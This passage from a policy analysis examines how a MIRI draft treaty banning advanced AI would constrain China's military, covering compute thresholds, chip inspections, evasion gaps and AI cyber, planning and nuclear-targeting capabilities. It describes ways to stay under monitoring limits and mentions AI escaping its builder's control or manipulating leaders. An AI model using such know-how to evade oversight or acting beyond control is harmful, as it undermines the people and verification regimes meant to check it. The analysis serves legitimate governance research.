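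A more capable model would make fewer mistakes and could give better reasons for its advice, which might persuade commanders to rely on it for more tasks. But it would still be unclear who is responsible for a wrong decision. Commanders might even find the model harder to trust, because people find it difficult to check the reasoning of a system that is better at the task than they are. The party's reluctance would therefore limit what the PLA gained from advanced AI without a ban, and so reduce what it would lose under one. The limit is firmest for nuclear weapons, because China has publicly affirmed that humans must control the decision to use them.

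## What a worldwide ban would prohibit and what it would leave to armed forces

No government has adopted a ban on advanced AI, so any estimate of how much one would set back the PLA has to start from a proposal. The most detailed published proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. It describes its numbers as best guesses and acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same limits.

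### The main rules

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
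- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training) of a model that already existed when the agreement began.

The top limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. China could keep using DeepSeek-V3 but could not train another model on that scale, even one no better than those it already had. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is cautious because it is uncertain how much compute a dangerous model would take.

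The limits apply to both narrow and general-purpose AI. A model that only guided missiles would be illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP unless exempted. The definition of training also includes fine-tuning and learning by trial and error in a simulator.

The draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities declared to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. The limit is on computing capacity, so a user could keep 48 chips that are each a third as fast. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring. Ordinary advanced chips, such as those in radars and missiles, could move freely between member countries.

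Under Article VIII, governments would ban or closely control research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. These restrictions also cover designing better AI chips, improving how they are manufactured, and developing methods for training across scattered sites to escape monitoring. The article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or "robotics for specific tasks", provided the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

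An Executive Council would govern all this. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

### Weapons in the text

Article IV lets the technical body exempt safe activities from the training limits. It lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and leaves room for others, but does not list weapons. No article forbids military use of AI as such, so an armed force could use AI to choose targets as long as it followed the rules on training, chips and research.

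Later articles do use military terms, but for other purposes. Article VII allows different checks at sites that matter for national security. Article XII permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, to stop someone from building superintelligence, and forbids using that permission as a pretext for wider military aims. A PLA data centre could therefore become a lawful target under the agreement if it hosted a prohibited training run, but not for running targeting software.

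The lack of a military exemption would matter only for large training runs. If the PLA wanted to train a targeting model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to persuade the technical body that the project was safe, and the United States could veto the exemption. Civilian exemptions might help the PLA indirectly. If a Chinese car maker trained a driving model under the exemption for self-driving vehicles, the PLA could probably adapt it to drive military supply trucks.

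Scher and colleagues suggest some limits on military use in a hypothetical account of how countries might work up to the agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China would jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. These promises would build on their 2024 understanding that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They would be political commitments separate from the agreement's fifteen articles.

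### How far 16 chips go

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so Scher and colleagues assume half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

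A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. The draft therefore puts large clusters under inspection first, even though some work on small ones will go unobserved.

Unobserved work could include adapting an existing model for military use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Two of these are the multiplication and addition needed to run the model forwards, and about four go to working out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, and only these active parameters count in the calculation.

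Suppose the PLA tuned such a model on 10 billion tokens of manuals, orders and exercise records, roughly the text of 75,000 long books. The compute would be:

6 × 37 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the monitoring threshold and less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3's original training took. The PLA would need about 45 billion tokens to reach the monitoring threshold and 450 billion to reach the level at which post-training is banned, and it may well not have that much useful text.

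Memory is a tighter constraint than the FLOP limit here. Sixteen H100s together have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up about 670 of that in 8-bit form. Adjusting all the parameters requires storing several extra numbers for each, which would not fit. The PLA would have to either leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, or move the job to a larger cluster in a declared facility. The run would still need no approval there, but inspectors would monitor the chips.

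Scher and colleagues also leave unclear whether several tuning runs on the same model count as one. If they don't, a developer could legally do many small runs that total well over 10²² FLOP. Negotiators would probably want to close this gap.

### The PLA's uses, one by one

The models that the PLA puts in weapons need far less training compute than the monitored level. Suppose a ship detector uses 100 billion operations to process one image, and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on a million images, 100 times each, would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the monitored level. Software that steers a drone in formation can be smaller still. A network with a million parameters, trained for 10 billion simulated steps, would use about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, not counting the simulator's own calculations.

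In the table, "free" means the PLA would need no approval for the training and would not have to declare the chips. "Inspected" means foreign inspectors would have to approve the training or monitor the chips.

| PLA use | What it requires | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition in drones and missiles | Training far below 10²² FLOP; a small chip in each weapon | Free |
| Swarm control | Small models trained in simulators | Free, with some doubt about very large swarms |
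| Planning aids built on existing models | Tuning below 10²² FLOP; up to 16 H100-equivalents | Free |
| One large model for satellite images | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspected |
| Large headquarters models | An existing general-purpose model on more than 16 H100-equivalents | Inspected |
| Heavy retraining of existing models | More than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| New frontier models | Far more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

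The satellite model is the main case in which the draft would affect narrow AI. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of image data would take 6 × 10²² FLOP. The model could only interpret satellite images, but the PLA would still need an American inspector's written approval to train it.

The doubt about swarms comes from the definition of a cluster, which includes chips that are in the same place or are networked to do a job together. Suppose each drone carries a chip that performs 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By the draft's formula, 200 such drones add up to about two H100-equivalents, well within the limit, but about 1,600 would exceed it, whether they were flying together or sitting in a warehouse. Read literally, the draft would require the PLA to keep a stock of drones that large in a declared data facility. Scher and colleagues surely don't intend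 this, and they say that a more precise definition of an AI chip would have to go into an annex, so the PLA would have good reason to care about the annex's wording.

The research rules could affect drones too. A more efficient chip would let a drone recognise more kinds of target for the same weight and battery power, but Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and does not exempt small ones. PLA engineers could keep improving the recognition software, since that is research on a specific application, but they might have to run it on the same generation of chips for decades.

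The limits would also restrict the wartime learning that some PLA theorists hope for. The PLA could retrain a ship detector every night without approval, but using more than 10²² FLOP to retrain a large shared model would require an American inspector's signature, and in a war over Taiwan the United States might be the enemy. If the agreement survived such a war at all, the PLA would have to rely on small updates.

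### Inspectors and military computers

To get a medium-sized training run approved, the PLA would have to submit the training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data. For the satellite model, that data would show which American ships the PLA had photographed, how clearly, and perhaps which ones its analysts had mislabelled.

Scher and colleagues include safeguards meant to protect classified data, among other things. The technical body would log every access, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. But Article X also requires the body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. It is hard to see how it could do this and still protect secret military data.

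The PLA could keep its secret images from inspectors by splitting the training into two stages. It could train a large model on commercial satellite images, which inspectors could examine, and then tune the model on secret images in a run below 10²² FLOP. The draft appears to allow this approach, which would probably give the PLA most of what it wanted.

The PLA would have to show the United States even fewer secrets under another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version has the same FLOP limits but leaves approval to an international agency, which shares information about a run with other governments only if it finds a violation. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline. A 15-member council, which includes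 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, oversees the agency and decides most matters by majority vote, so China would lose its veto.

Large clusters would need continuous monitoring even if nobody trained AI on them. MIRI's definition covers every supercomputer, including military machines that simulate aircraft or warheads and have little to do with AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Article VII therefore allows more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security at sensitive sites, but every site must still be checked. If inspectors can't establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, the owner has to switch them off.

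Some of the checks would suit military sites better than others. The technical body could ask to rerun a sample of the declared work, but a headquarters might then have to show outsiders its war plans. It could also require remote switches that disable the chips. The Council would need Chinese consent to use them, but PLA commanders would still worry that an enemy could break into the system and disable the chips at their headquarters.

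Limiting the speed of the cables between chips looks more acceptable. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge numbers of small corrections to its parameters, but they exchange much less when they run it. Slow cables therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing armed forces to run models, and inspectors can check a cable without reading any files. The method depends on current algorithms and still needs work. MIRI published a project on reducing the method's risks in July 2026.

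Inspections of undeclared sites would be rarer. If the United States suspected that a PLA base was hiding a cluster, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so China could block the inspection. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

Under the agreement, China could not escape inspections and keep its large clusters by withdrawing before a war. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If China complied, the PLA would lose its large headquarters models when it might want them most, but a government on the brink of war might not comply.

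### Running the models that already exist

The draft would leave existing models in use, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI. A PLA headquarters could keep a copy of DeepSeek-V3, or of any better open-weight model published before the ban, and use it for as long as the hardware lasted.

Two servers would be enough for many staff officers to question a model such as DeepSeek-V3 at once. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. Even at 5 per cent of their peak speed, the 16 H100s in two servers could produce about 21,000 tokens a second, or about 16,000 English words. A large national headquarters might want more computing power, which it could have in a declared facility.

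More inference can also make the same model more useful. A headquarters could ask for 100 plans instead of one, have the model criticise each, and test the best in a simulator. *The Inference Gap* warns that developers can get abilities close to the frontier by keeping training below a legal threshold and using inference heavily. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that rapid growth in this use of inference would derail regulation based on training compute. The PLA's planning aids could therefore keep improving for some time after training stopped, though they would still have the original model's blind spots.

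The draft is not entirely clear about how much of this improvement would be legal. Its list of methods for creating frontier models does not include prompting, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. But in their commentary on the research rules, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict advances in inference algorithms. A better way to search for gaps in an air defence plan would probably count as a specific application, but a general method that made every model reason better probably would not.

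Scher and colleagues conclude that once models can do AI research by themselves, a ban has to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. Suppose a ban stopped all large training runs, but a data centre could still run 10,000 copies of a model as good as a human AI researcher. The copies might find a way to train a much stronger model with a hundredth of the compute. A run that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 10²², which 16 H100s could manage in about a week.

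In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously good enough for this. Models have become much stronger since, so a ban that began in 2027 might need to limit inference from the start. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a later MIRI fellowship project, examines how inference scaling affects the draft's thresholds.

Inference limits would change the table considerably, especially for headquarters models. An inspector checking whether a model is doing forbidden research would ideally read its users' questions and its answers. AI companies already monitor some requests this way, for example to catch people who want to make biological weapons. But no army would let a rival read its officers' questions during a crisis. Negotiators could instead cap the speed of military clusters, allow only an approved list of older models,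 or install a sealed automatic monitor that reports only violations. A speed cap would be the easiest to verify, but it would also take away some of the fast planning that the PLA wants from AI.

Small clusters could also become subject to inspection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued despite the research ban, the technical body would have to lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to keep the same level of control. Its director could make such a change immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A headquarters with two servers would then need inspectors, while the small models in drones and missiles would remain well below any likely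 limit.

### Bans with a different scope

A ban could also cover only superintelligence. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for proceeding. Taken literally, such a prohibition would let the PLA train new frontier models, connect them to its command systems and use them in weapons research, provided they stayed short of superintelligence. China's armed forces would lose very little while superintelligence remained out of reach.

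Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability after building the system, so it is hard to know when development should stop. Their draft agreement avoids the test by assuming that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The 2026 conference version of their paper presents the agreement as an example of what the signatories' prohibition could look like in practice.

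Governments that wanted to ban only superintelligence could choose a higher limit. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let China train a model with more than 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and the PLA could adapt that model for planning. Some new general-purpose models would then move from "prohibited" to "inspected" in the table. The ban would do less harm to China's military, but it would also leave a smaller margin of safety. The harm therefore depends at least as much on the limit negotiators set as on whether they call the agreement a ban on superintelligence or on advanced AI.

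Unlike a ban on advanced AI, a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict what weapons do, whatever the size of the models inside them. Scher and colleagues mention a useful precedent, an international protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people but does not restrict laser research or other military lasers. A similar treaty might prohibit weapons that select and attack people or vehicles without a human decision.

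Such a treaty would affect much of what the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted. A swarm that searched a valley for launchers and attacked them without human approval would be illegal, even if each drone carried only a tiny model. A drone would probably be legal if it lost its video link ten seconds before hitting a target its operator had chosen. Software that assigned missiles to ships would be legal if a commander approved each strike. The PLA could train frontier models of any size, as long as people made the final decisions about attacks.

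Limits on autonomous weapons would in one respect be harder to verify than limits on large AI clusters. Clusters are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers, but the difference between a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be a single software setting. An army could require human approval in training and turn that requirement off when a war began, especially if the enemy was jamming its radio links.

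Governments could adopt both treaties, since they overlap very little. Together they would stop the PLA from training new frontier models and from letting weapons choose their own targets. The PLA could still use ship detection, data fusion, logistics forecasts and planning aids built on existing models, with officers approving the strikes.

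## Military capabilities that depend on more advanced AI

MIRI's draft ban would stop both China and the United States from training better general-purpose models. The PLA would lose whatever it could have done with such models (China's lost opportunity), but it would also not have to face them in American hands (China's relief). These effects can differ greatly in size, because a capability that fits one side's war plans may be of little use to the other.

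Researchers have repeatedly tested frontier models on simulated computer networks, but most writing on AI and nuclear submarines, or on superintelligence as a weapon, offers arguments rather than test results.

### Cyber operations

In a war, a cyberattack might steal plans, corrupt the data a headquarters relies on, or shut down the ports that supply an army. The attackers have to find a flaw, write software that exploits it, work their way to the computers they are targeting, and adapt whenever something fails. Few people can do all this well. The work suits a general-purpose model because it combines programming, reading technical documents and solving unexpected problems, and a state can run many copies of the model at once.

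The best public measurements of AI cyber capabilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten.

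These networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

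Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts, so cost would hardly limit a government.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. The network was small, had no real users, and had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, looking for intruders. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on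 their own.

OpenAI had warned about GPT-6 Astra a few months earlier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the designation partly on expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

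OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also concluded that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may define "hardened" differently.

Military networks are harder to judge from these tests because many have no connection to the internet, run unusual equipment and have people watching them. The civilian networks that support an army are closer to what AISI tested, and an American force crossing the Pacific would depend on commercial ports, shipping firms and fuel suppliers. Attacking those would fit the PLA's expectation of winning by breaking up the enemy's system. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to use more advanced AI for cyber operations as it becomes available.

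How much of this a ban would take away depends heavily on when it began. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The PLA would probably already have such a model, and could go on using it, if the ban began at the end of that year, but it might not if the ban began in January.

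The PLA would also lose whatever came after Astra, and that loss could be large. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. After two years, models could complete tasks about 34 times as long at the faster rate, or eight times as long at the slower one. AISI warns against treating either rate as a forecast, and only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more.

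A ban would relieve China of having to defend its networks against the American successors to Astra. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers a state whose AI could find every intrusion in the state's systems while disabling the enemy's command networks. He thinks such a state could fight much better with conventional weapons, at least for a while, but he is unsure whether this scenario is realistic.

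If both sides had strong AI for cyberattack, Fearon expects each to become less confident that any complex operation would work. A commander whose missiles missed would not know whether the cause was a malfunction or a cyberattack. This uncertainty would discourage whichever side had to move first, which in a war over Taiwan would normally be China. A ban might therefore remove one reason for China to hesitate, while also denying it a weapon.

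A ban would also give defenders some time. Without stronger models exposing new flaws every few months, each country could use existing models to find flaws in its own software and repair them. Only the countries that made the repairs would benefit.

### Planning a campaign across days and domains

The decision aids the PLA is developing mostly help with one task at a time, such as matching missiles to ships. A campaign links thousands of these tasks over days or weeks. In a blockade of Taiwan, for example, submarines would have to sail days before the missile brigades fired, and refuelling aircraft would have to take off before the fighters that needed them. If a storm delayed the minelaying ships by 12 hours, the staff would have to rework much of the timetable and make sure every unit received the change.

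Besides working faster, an AI that could do this reliably could keep several complete alternative plans up to date for a headquarters, so that a commander could switch from blockading one port to striking an airfield without waiting a day for a new plan. It could also check whether the naval part of a plan used up missiles that the air force was counting on.

Errors compound over a campaign plan as they do along a kill chain, but a campaign has far more steps. If a plan needs 200 correct decisions in a row and nobody catches mistakes, a model that gets each decision right 99 per cent of the time would complete it only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would succeed 82 per cent of the time. In practice a planner can recover from many mistakes, so a model that can detect its own errors does not need to be as accurate.

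The Zero Energy runs are some evidence of this kind of recovery. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs typically lasted more than 42 hours, and both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security. But an attacker on a computer network can usually tell quickly whether an attempt has worked, and can try again. A commander may learn that a command post was a decoy only two days after using up missiles on it.

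Fearon argues that some limits would remain however capable AI became. It could not predict events that result from complex processes it can't observe. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no AI can know the choice until the general gives the order. Better models might improve military simulations, but the simulations would still rest on assumptions. The United States has never fought a modern China, so officers would have no such war to check the simulations against and would find it hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

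A ban could deprive China of a large opportunity, because the PLA hopes that software will make up for its commanders' lack of experience. Present models are least proven at coordinating four services for a month, which is a much bigger job than replacing one officer at a desk. A ban would also give China some relief by denying the same software to the United States. American commanders have more experience, but they would have to direct forces scattered across ships, distant bases and allied countries, so they too would gain from software that kept a complicated plan together.

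Better AI might also help either side hit more targets, faster and more accurately. Fearon thinks that a country which gained this ability first could use it to seize territory. For example, China could try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He considers those forces already dangerously exposed to Chinese missiles. The United States could make them harder to hit by keeping submarines, bombers and road-mobile launchers dispersed and moving, though this would take time.

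He guesses that if both sides had the better targeting, the defender would gain more, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Ships carrying a landing force across the Taiwan Strait would be even more exposed. So under a ban, China would give up a real advantage if it expected to get this capability first, but it might welcome the ban if it expected Taiwan and the United States to get the capability at about the same time.

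### Weapons research

General-purpose AI could speed up weapons research by doing more of the work engineers do between tests, such as reading the results, changing the simulation, writing new control software and proposing the next design. Narrow AI already helps with parts of this. Fearon notes that machine learning has solved or greatly advanced well-defined computing problems such as protein folding, and that a solution can sometimes lead almost directly to a product such as a drug.

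Turning a technical solution into a weapon usually takes much more work. In Fearon's example, an AI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but people still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small production questions. The armed forces then have to reorganize and retrain to use the swarms, which requires thousands more decisions, often among people who disagree.

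Suppose a hypothetical new missile takes ten years to develop, with three spent on design, four on testing and three on setting up production. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 7.3 years. Even instant design would leave seven years. Better simulation might also replace half the tests and bring the total down to 5.3 years, but only if the engineers trusted the simulation enough to skip those tests.

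Software development involves less waiting. Suppose an update that lets a missile resist a new kind of jamming takes 12 months to write and six to test. With the same tenfold gain in writing speed, it would be ready in about seven months instead of 18. Jamming, recognition and navigation all change through updates like this, so better AI would probably affect the military balance soonest in these areas.

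Materials research is slower. A model might list a thousand promising heat-resistant alloys in a day, but a laboratory has to make and test them. Some tests can't be hurried because they measure how a part holds up after thousands of hours of use. Robots could prepare and measure more samples at once, but that would again require building equipment.

The ban would stop only some of this. Chinese engineers could still train models for aerodynamics or alloys within the compute limits, and existing general-purpose models can already write much engineering software. The engineers would not get later models that might have run more of a project without help.

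Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of advanced AI may come from making arms production radically more efficient. He regards this mainly as a political and organizational problem, which is a reason to doubt that the country with the best model would automatically benefit most. China's factories already turn designs into large numbers of drones and batteries, so it would gain a lot from better designs. Without a ban, the United States, which is short of ammunition, might use advanced AI to redesign its missiles for cheaper production or to automate its plants. A ban would help China by prolonging the American shortage.

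Biological weapons are an exception to much of this, because a pathogen can spread without a factory. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about states, which have more to fear from retaliation. States also risk infecting their own people, and human genetic variation would probably make it hard to target a pathogen at one population. China would therefore give up little of military value if AI progress in this field stopped, and it would gain some protection, mostly from people outside any government's control.

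### Nuclear forces

China's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion or nuclear attack as long as enough of them would survive a first strike to destroy American cities. China does not need to match the American arsenal to do this. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, a small and poor country that far stronger neighbours dare not invade. An AI could remove this protection by helping the United States find and destroy nearly all of China's weapons before China could use them.

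Ballistic-missile submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile missiles survive by moving between roads, tunnels and sheds. Both leave faint traces, such as engine noise, tyre tracks, radio signals and regular supply deliveries. An AI that could combine these traces might find a submarine or mobile launcher that no single sensor could.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a version of this argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), well before current AI models. They argued that more accurate missiles had undone much of the protection that hardened silos provide, and that better remote sensing was making nuclear forces harder to hide.

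The number of sensors needed to find submarines depends heavily on each sensor's range. If an underwater sensor can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres takes about 3,200 sensors. Software that doubled the range by picking out fainter sounds would reduce this to about 800. The attacker would still have to build those sensors, maintain them at sea and keep them connected, and the software could not detect a submarine whose sound never reached a sensor.

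Mobile missiles are hard to hit from long range because they can move while the attacker's missile is in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away by then. The attacker would have to track the truck continuously or fire from much closer.

The smaller a country's arsenal, the more likely an attacker is to destroy all of it. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. A country with 50 launchers would keep five on average, and its chance of losing all of them would be about half of 1 per cent. If AI raised the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, the chance of losing all 50 would rise to about 60 per cent. At that higher rate, a country with 500 launchers would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of losing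 them all.

China's nuclear forces are much more exposed to attack than those of the United States. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s in 2024, while the United States has several thousand warheads. Warhead counts are only a rough guide to this exposure, because an attacker has to destroy launchers, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. China has been adding warheads and launchers, which reduces its exposure whether or not advanced AI is banned.

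Fearon does not expect AI to make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse the attack on the real targets. The probabilities in the example hold only if strikes fail independently, but a single faulty assumption about Chinese decoys could make many fail together. An American president would have to act on an estimated chance of success that no one could test.

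The defender can also make the problem harder by using decoys. Nine convincing decoys for each of the 50 launchers would leave the attacker with 500 objects to find and tell apart. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon cites, Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that combining the data needed for such a strike may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. But his claim is about the general problem, and an approximate answer might be good enough against a careless defender.

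A cyberattack on China's nuclear command system would not require finding the weapons first. Fearon thinks such an attack would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. China could respond by isolating more of the system from outside networks, but it would have to leave some channels open because submarines and mobile launchers need to receive orders.

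He is equally doubtful that AI could provide a near-perfect missile defence. Manoeuvring weapons can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of objects to track. A country can also deliver a nuclear weapon by other means, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which Russia seems to have developed partly out of concern about American missile defence. If submarines at sea ever became easy to detect, China could even move its missile submarines to Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

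These arguments are fairly convincing against a reliable first strike, but weaker against a gradual loss of confidence in deterrence. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike on unchanged forces, and that restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous. New tracking software might take months to install, while a quieter class of submarine takes many years to build. He considers a deliberate American attack unlikely even if the odds improved. A greater risk is that in a crisis each government would fear the other was about to strike and be tempted to go first.

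A ban would take away little chance for China to disarm the United States. Even with excellent tracking, China would have to find nearly every American missile submarine at sea, and one survivor could destroy dozens of targets. China's relief from the American threat could be considerable, but a ban would provide only part of it. The United States could still launch more satellites and improve its narrow AI for sonar and image recognition. The ban would mainly protect China from advanced AI that could combine such tools, find weaknesses in its command system and coordinate an attack.

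### The claim of decisive advantage

Some writers think these capabilities would arrive together, and so fast that the first country to develop superintelligence could disarm all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all others. Fearon cites it among the works that compare the military effects of AI to those of nuclear weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, lists the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" first. The other four problems are a shift in the global balance of power, nonexperts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI that threatens security by acting on its own, and greater strategic instability.

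Written out in full, the claim about disarming rivals needs five premises:

1. One country builds superintelligence while its rivals are still well behind.
2. It turns the AI's ideas into working military capabilities before they catch up.
3. These capabilities can destroy, disable or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.
4. The rival neither stops the project beforehand nor finds a countermeasure in time.
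5. The builder keeps control of the AI throughout.

Several of the premises are probably correlated, because an AI that could design a near-perfect missile defence would presumably also be good at running factories and spotting sabotage. Giving each premise a modest probability and multiplying would therefore probably underestimate the chance that all of them are true.

The need to build hardware makes a sudden advantage less likely. If winning requires a million new sensors or interceptors, rivals will probably notice the factories and have years to respond. Defenders of the claim can reply that a superintelligence would start with cyberattacks, which need no factories, or that it could direct robots to build more robots. The first reply is stronger, given the cyber results of 2026, but AISI's networks are very different from an isolated nuclear command system.

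Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He objects that if one may assume any ability that physics permits, no policy could protect against the result. He adds that racing for such power would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Someone who finds superhuman manipulation plausible will not accept this as a refutation. Much of the disagreement is about what intelligence alone can do without better sensors, more hardware or cooperative people.

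Rivals might also sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten such sabotage, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat is somewhat credible because large data centres are hard to hide and depend on outside power.

In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a builder might prevent such attacks by hardening and concealing its facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering transparency and shared technology so that rivals have less reason to strike. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage if the victim can't prove who did it.

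Mueller also stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI. China might attack American data centres out of fear of a first strike that was never possible. Miles Brundage, who wrote the chapter on competition, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. A ban that both sides could verify would reduce this fear whether or not it was justified.

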